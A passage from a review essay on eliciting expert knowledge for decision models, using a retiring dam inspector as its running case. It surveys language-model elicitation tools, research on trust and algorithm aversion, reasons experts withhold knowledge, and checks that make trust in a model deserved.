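In *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), the expert states what she accepts and what she denies, and the language model instead looks for conflicts among her statements. Suppose the inspector has said that clear water can wait, that Gorsley's water is clear, and that Gorsley needs repair this year. The model points out that these statements conflict. She can withdraw one, refine one ("clear water can wait unless the flow has doubled") or reply that there is no conflict. If she agrees that they conflict, the program records the inference behind the conflict, and the record of the conversation becomes the knowledge base.

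This goes further than Clancey did, since Allen holds that knowledge has no definite form until people express and defend it. It also reduces the harm from a language model's mistakes. If the model reports a conflict that isn't there, the expert rejects it and has wasted one turn. This works only if she is willing to contradict a fluent program, and Allen acknowledges that it doesn't help with conflicts the model misses.

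Allen tried the system with one real expert in one session, using a 350-word section of PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The expert had helped edit the family of standards that includes PROV-O. The model drew ten statements from the text and raised seven challenges. By the end there were nineteen statements and nine recorded inferences, and the expert had withdrawn one claim after remembering another document. Six of the seven challenges matched problems that the standard's designers had documented.

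That is a respectable result for one conversation, but the expert already knew those debates, and the model may have learned about them in training because they were public. Allen calls the case illustrative and says it doesn't test whether the method can bring out anything the expert had not considered.

The knowledge base would also trouble the ministry because a recorded inference holds only for the exact statements in it. If the inspector has accepted that cloudy water means repair, the program can't conclude "repair" for a dam with cloudy water and an old spillway until she accepts that combination too. Allen presents this as a way for new detail to overturn a conclusion, and reports that it matches what PROV's designers intended. But almost any extra statement has this effect, relevant or not, so the match is weak evidence of what the expert knows. Ripple-down rules keep a conclusion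 until the expert names an exception, which suits a repair list much better.

Elenchus doesn't need a knowledge engineer during the dialogue, but someone first had to write the 786 lines of instructions that tell the model how to conduct it. Allen also cites research by Zhao and colleagues, who found that experts struggle to get good results from language models unless a researcher helps them.

### Expert Mind's unfinished test

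The case closest to the inspector's is a system for energy companies whose senior engineers are about to retire. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes recording experts in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and while they think aloud. A language model then sorts the transcripts into facts, decision criteria, warning signs and lessons learned. The expert approves each item before it goes into a searchable store. When a younger engineer asks a question, the program finds the relevant items and the model writes an answer that cites them.

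Cervera has no results yet, and the accuracy of over 85 percent in the paper is a target. The design leaves the interviewing largely unchanged and uses a language model for the analysis afterwards, which Shadbolt described as the most laborious part of thinking aloud. This would save a lot of work if it succeeds, but the quality of the knowledge store would still depend on what the interviewer drew out of the expert.

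### Can anyone write down how to ask?

Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *BC Protocol* that no procedure can replace the interviewer. Drawing on Polanyi, they reason that if people can't fully put tacit knowledge into a procedure, and knowing what to ask next is tacit knowledge, then no script can make someone a good questioner. They conclude that project teams should put their effort into choosing the right pair of people.

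The expert and the questioner must both care more about the truth than about looking good, and the questioner must notice when the expert skips a step. He should know enough to follow her but not so much that he shares her assumptions. Zou and Xu also have him decide when to stop, because an expert will stop soonest where a judgement feels most obvious to her, which is often where she has left out the most.

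The knowledge engineer's hardest task is to pose cases in which one of the expert's unstated assumptions is false. If the inspector says that Crowden can wait because its water is clear, the engineer might ask, "What if nobody had been there since March?" Her judgment assumes a recent visit, and the model needs to include that condition.

Zou and Xu tested the method on themselves. Xu, the expert, explained judgements about detective and mystery fiction in 20 samples taken from conversations with Zou, and in 20 that he wrote alone. They wanted the explanations as training material for language models. Three language models scored them from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which:

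| Quality | Conversation | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Complete chain of reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| "What if" alternatives explored | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Information for its length | 3.02 | 4.07 |

Only the first and last differences are too large to attribute to chance. The first is very large, but people hesitate and correct themselves when they talk and delete such things when they write, so Xu might have scored nearly as well by talking to a recorder alone. The third row shows no gain, and it matters most to the ministry because a good questioner is supposed to bring out unstated premises. Zou and Xu suggest that the scoring instructions may have been poor, or that Zou needed training in that kind of question. Either could be true, but at present the experiment doesn't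 support the central claim.

Zou and Xu's argument is stronger against scripts than against machines. A language model picks up much of its skill from examples, as a good interviewer does, so it could in principle learn to ask questions that nobody can write a rule for. Zou and Xu even compare their preference for people over procedures with the move in AI from hand-written rules to neural networks. Procedure also did better in the OntoAgent tests than their argument would suggest, since adding the outline alone raised GPT-5.1's score from 13 to 41 percent. They could fairly reply that the clients in those tests had their answers written down.

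### The engineer's remaining work

The evidence varies a great deal from one of the engineer's tasks to another:

| Task | Replacement | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a correction without upsetting earlier cases | Ripple-down rules | Pathologists in routine work |
| Finding the faulty step in a conclusion | TEIRESIAS | A demonstration with a planted fault |
| Remembering which subjects to ask about | OntoAgent | Simulated clients and six students |
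| Pointing out contradictions | Elenchus | One expert in one session |
| Sorting transcripts into usable items | Expert Mind | Nobody yet |

None of these projects shows a program deciding what the model is for. *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes what can happen when people skip that step. A bank gave a language model full access to its performance data, and a manager asked why one region had reached only 80 percent on a deposit measure. The language model repeated the figure and added some others. It could retrieve all the data, but its designers hadn't specified which causes it should look for.

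Yu and Zhao now have people specify in advance how results depend on actions, resources and outside conditions. Their bank pilot is preliminary, and newer models may need less of this help. But somebody still has to tell any model whether the ministry wants the list for next year's budget or for tonight's reservoir levels.

The programs also work only from what the expert types, says or rates. A knowledge engineer who walks along the foot of a dam with the inspector can see her stop to press the ground with her boot, and can ask what she felt. A camera and a language model might do some of this, but none of these projects tried it.

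None of these studies had a person and a language model interview the same experts. The ministry could run a small trial with perhaps eight inspectors from neighbouring regions. Each would have one session with a knowledge engineer and one with a language model. Half would start with the model, because the first session will remind inspectors of things they then mention in the second. The ministry would then turn each set of answers into rules and test how well those rules predict the same inspector's decisions on dams that neither interviewer had discussed.

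Until somebody has done that, the ministry would be wise to keep the engineer for the start of the project, when he and the inspector choose the cases and decide what the form should record. Once the model is running, the inspector can correct it herself with ripple-down exceptions. A language model could look for contradictions in her answers between sessions, since a false alarm takes up only a minute of her time.

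## How elicitation affects trust

If the inspector distrusts what her answers are for, she will be less frank and the interviews will produce little, whoever conducts them. The official needs to trust the model's advice enough to spend his budget on it. After the inspector retires, her successors will have to rely on a model they didn't help build, and they may trust it much less than she does.

The Kyiv group claims that experts trust the process more if someone explains how the program turns their estimates into a recommendation, and that recommendations based on inconsistent estimates will "provoke distrust" in the decision-maker. Kadenko offers both claims as reasons for following the group's procedure but tests neither.

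Whether inconsistency causes distrust probably depends on whether the decision-maker can see it. An official who gets only a ranked list can't tell how much the estimates behind it differed. People who see the differences may still accept the result, as Phillips's manufacturing board did when it approved a new design without agreeing on the numbers.

The group's remedy could also lead officials to trust the model more than they should. The group sends outlying estimates back to the experts until their answers are consistent enough. Nobody can tell from the final figures whether an inspector changed her mind or gave way because she wanted to go home. The ministry could test whether this affects trust by giving several officials the same list of dams, telling only half of them how much the experts had disagreed, and comparing how many in each half follow the list.

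### A tutorial for doctors

There is some evidence on what explaining the method does. In August 1980 Stanford ran a tutorial in which 15 doctors and computer scientists taught other doctors about medical consultation programs. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 85 doctors who had signed up and 61 who had not. The doctors rated 15 possible demands on such a program from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These were the three highest and three lowest averages:

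| The program should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its advice | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The doctors mostly wanted to see a program's reasons and did not insist that it always be right. But most of them had never used such a program, and a doctor who had just received bad advice about a patient might be less forgiving.

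Half of those who attended the tutorial filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. The number of computing concepts they said they knew had risen from 15.0 to 25.5. The tutorial had also made them more demanding, raising their average demand rating from 0.44 to 0.72, but it had not made them noticeably more willing to use the programs. They accepted 6.0 of the eight listed uses of computers, compared with 5.8 before, a difference that could easily be chance.

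Acceptance had little room to rise, and the most sceptical doctors had probably stayed away. Before the tutorial, doctors who knew more about computing had higher expectations of it, but teaching the others about computing did not raise their expectations. A knowledge engineer whose method is trusted by well-informed experts therefore shouldn't assume that their knowledge caused that trust.

These doctors were prospective users and weren't asked for their own knowledge, so the result doesn't refute the Kyiv group's claim about experts. But it suggests that coaching could make an inspector more demanding. She might ask why the model puts each dam where it does, which would be good for the model even if a questionnaire showed no increase in trust.

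### Taking part in building the model

Helping to build a model may increase clients' trust in it more than a lecture about modelling would. In **group model building**, clients help to build a simulation of their own problem, usually one that shows how quantities such as staff and unfinished work affect each other over time. *Group Model Building*, a 1999 working paper by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, covers 81 such projects. Clients felt committed to the results in 27 of the 30 projects whose reports mentioned commitment. Clients' reactions, a category that included trust, were positive in all 21 reports that mentioned them.

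A score of 21 out of 21 reflects what people publish more than how well the method works. Rouwette and colleagues themselves suspected a bias towards success. In more than three-quarters of the projects, the evidence came largely from what clients said, alone or in a group, and both clients and consultants had reasons to play down failures. Only two studies measured insight or agreement objectively. By a more sober measure, about half of the 64 projects on real problems led to changes in the organisation.

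In one failure that is particularly relevant to the ministry, the participants generally agreed that their diagrams pointed to solutions, but the managers, who had not helped to build the model, did not act on it because it left out some relevant aspects. The inspector's successors could easily react in the same way, because they will notice what is missing but won't have been there when the group decided to leave it out.

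The final version of the review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), covered 107 projects and found that researchers reported and assessed them in too many different ways. The evidence has improved since then. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments. They found some evidence that the method supports communication and consensus better than ordinary facilitation, though they still wanted more objective measures alongside the surveys. This is fair support for the idea that building a model together helps a group agree, but it doesn't show that the model they agree on is good.

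### A little control over the advice

People who had no part in building a model may still trust it more if they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to predict how well American high school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how far people could adjust its forecasts if they chose to use it:

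| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |

Two percentiles is hardly any control, but it won over almost as many people as ten.

In a third study, 818 people had to use the model for their first ten forecasts, and only some could adjust it. They then chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 percent chose to use it without any changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. The people who had been able to adjust it also thought more highly of the model's accuracy relative to their own, although everyone had used the same model. Part of the difference may be that people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had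 not yet seen their own errors.

The adjustments rarely helped. In the second round, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust its estimates by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who could change them freely, and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. People picked their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the tight limit seems to have reduced the error from people's worst guesses.

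Such a limit would suit an official who can't judge a wet slope. He could swap two adjacent dams on the list and would probably feel better about signing it. But the inspector may know something that isn't in the model. If she finds that a drain has gone quiet, she needs to be able to move that dam from fortieth place to first. The ministry could let inspectors overrule the model completely as long as they write down why.

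### Correcting a model's mistakes

Correcting a system's mistakes may reduce people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone said whether each answer was right. In half the conditions, people also deleted the wrong boxes and drew the missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this. The system did not exist, and the researchers had prepared all the answers by hand and made 18 of them wrong.

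The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over three rounds, as if it were learning. Honeycutt and colleagues suggested that spending time on the mistakes made them easier to remember.

A later study by the same researchers, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), weakens the case. It extended the face experiment to separate the effect of making corrections from that of believing the system was learning. Neither had a significant effect on trust among the 107 participants, some of them from the earlier study, although the paper's abstract says that feedback lowered trust. People who made corrections did get a worse impression of how the system had changed over time.

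Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that judged whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. Some participants also chose which words best showed the subject, which is partly a matter of opinion. Again, giving feedback made no detectable difference to trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think feedback damages trust when there is one right answer but not when the answer is a matter of judgement. They may be right, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as using text instead of pictures, and the damage to trust was clear only in 2020.

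If the effect is real, ripple-down rules are the method most susceptible to it, because the inspector has to act only when the model is wrong. After a year, she may think it is wrong most of the time. A monthly count of the dams on which she and the model agreed would take almost no effort and would help her judge the model more fairly.

### Trusted models and good ones

People can trust a poor model or distrust a good one. A group that spends two days building a model has reasons to like it that are unrelated to its quality. Its members know the arguments behind each weight, and rejecting the model would mean admitting that their two days of work were wasted. An official who took part may therefore defend a poor list of dams more firmly than a good one from a consultant he has never met.

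The textbook experiments show that people can keep trusting a flawed program. The researchers deliberately made the program treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of a history book. In both experiments, people thought the program was improving, even if they had given no feedback, although its accuracy stayed at 80 percent throughout. Participants may have rated it too low at first.

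People have refused to use many accurate models. Goldberg fitted formulas to psychologists' judgments, and the formulas matched patients' later diagnoses better than most of those psychologists did. Nearly forty years after he published that result, only 31 percent of 183 clinical psychologists used such formulas for their predictions, according to a survey that Dietvorst and colleagues cite. MYCIN did at least as well as the Stanford specialists in its meningitis trial but never went into clinical use. Its builders later put much more effort into what doctors would find acceptable.

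People can lose trust in a model after seeing it make a single mistake. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people were willing to use a model until they saw it make errors. Many then preferred a human forecaster, even though they had watched the model do better. The ministry should expect the same reaction the first time a dam from the bottom of its list develops a leak. Telling the official beforehand how many such leaks to expect in a normal year would help.

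### Why an expert might hold back

All of this assumes the inspector wants to help. The knowledge engineer usually isn't her boss, so he can't order her to give him her time, let alone her best thinking. If she holds something back, he probably won't find out.

**Fear of replacement** is the most obvious reason. In 1980 Stanford's doctors were not very worried about it. Teach and Shortliffe found that most of them didn't expect consultation programs to reduce the need for specialists. But the doctors were more willing to accept programs that helped them than programs that took over their tasks, and the programs of the time could do very little without a doctor. An inspector in 2026 has seen what language models can do and has good reason to wonder whether one could replace them.

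This inspector is retiring, so her job is safe, but her younger colleagues, some of whom she trained, may lose theirs. She may also hope the ministry will hire her back as a consultant, which it would have less reason to do if the knowledge base already contained everything she knows. A promise not to use the model to cut posts might reassure her, but only if the ministry makes it in writing and has kept such promises before.

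**Lack of credit** is another reason. The finished model may carry the name of the software company or the official who commissioned it, but not the name of the expert whose thirty years of experience went into it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite older research on human teams in which people trusted a leader more if he considered their views, and less if he asked for them and then ignored them. An inspector who gives fifty hours of interviews and never hears how they were used has little reason to take part again.

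Some developers go further and treat experts as a problem. *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) draws on interviews with 68 people who were developing AI for places with few resources. They tended to treat experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors who repeat standardised tasks. When the data turned out badly, the developers blamed the experts, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions. Because the interviews were with developers, they don't show whether these complaints were justified or how the experts responded.

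Such a complaint could easily arise at the ministry. Suppose the engineer sends the inspector 300 photographs of slopes to label "wet" or "dry". She labels some obviously wet slopes "dry" because it had rained that morning and the water doesn't matter. The engineer sees that her labels contradict the pictures and decides she was careless. He has missed the one thing only she could have told him, which is that this water should be ignored. If he complains to her manager, she is unlikely to explain it.

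*What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers use the word "expert", warns that experts' involvement can become extractive, especially when developers care mainly about how well the model performs. *Nontechnical problems in knowledge engineering* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1992) had already pointed out that nontechnical problems waste time, money and goodwill, and that people with technical training may find them harder to recognise.

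### Experts paid to train AI

AI companies have dealt with part of the problem by paying for expertise. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, so that its systems could learn junior bankers' work. Companies such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals for similar jobs.

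At that rate, fifty hours of the inspector's time, about what PUFF's lung specialist gave, would cost $7,500. That is far less than the cost of repairing a dam, so a ministry that expects her to do the interviews on top of her normal work is making a false economy.

Paying experts doesn't remove every reason to withhold what they know. The bankers had already left their banks, so they were helping to automate jobs they no longer held. Someone still in the profession might want much more than an hourly fee to help automate their own job. Hourly pay also rewards long answers, and payment per accepted task rewards whatever the reviewer likes. Neither gives an expert much reason to mention an awkward exception that nobody asked about.

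An employer can require its staff to pass on what they know. A ministry can check that a dam inspector came to the meeting and filled in every box, but it can't check whether she left anything out. Requiring it is therefore likely to work best for knowledge that is already partly documented, such as the order in which she visits the dams. The ministry depends on her goodwill for the rest.

### Checks that would make trust deserved

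The official can't see how frank the inspector was, but he can ask for evidence that the model works on dams nobody used to build it. Say the engineer sets aside 40 dams, and the inspector puts each in a repair class before she sees the model's answer. If she saw the answers first, she would probably agree with the model too often. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecasts first made forecasts that differed from them by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with about 19 for people who had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own.

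With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| | Inspector: repair | Inspector: wait |
|---|---|---|
| Model: repair | 5 | 3 |
| Model: wait | 3 | 29 |

The agreement rate alone could mislead the official. The model and the inspector agree on 34 of the 40 dams, or 85 percent, but a model that always output "wait" would agree on 32, or 80 percent, without finding a single dangerous dam. The official most needs to know that this model missed three of the eight dams that the inspector would repair. Someone who didn't help build the model should run the test, since the builders have a motive to explain away those three misses. The ministry should also keep the model's answers and compare them with any faults that appear later, because the inspector could be wrong too.

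The other useful check is a record of who said what. For each rule or weight, it would list who supplied it, the date, the dam they were discussing, whether the engineer or a language model had suggested the wording, and any later objections. One entry might show that the inspector supplied the exception for gravel banks while discussing Elsdon, and that a colleague has since questioned it for banks built before 1980.

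Such a record credits the inspector and gives her successors the explanations that Stanford's doctors wanted most. It can also lower trust where trust is too high. If the official finds that every rule about overtopping comes from one person who has never seen it happen, he should be less confident in that part of the list. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in inaccurate ones.

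However, a record that credits the inspector can also be used to blame her. If she says she was never quite sure about the Birk dam and it later fails, a lawyer may read her remark aloud in court. She could protect herself by saying only what is already in the manual. The ministry could limit who sees her remarks about particular dams while leaving her name on the general rules, though it can't promise to keep anything from a court. It should tell her all this before the first interview, because that is when she decides how frank to be.
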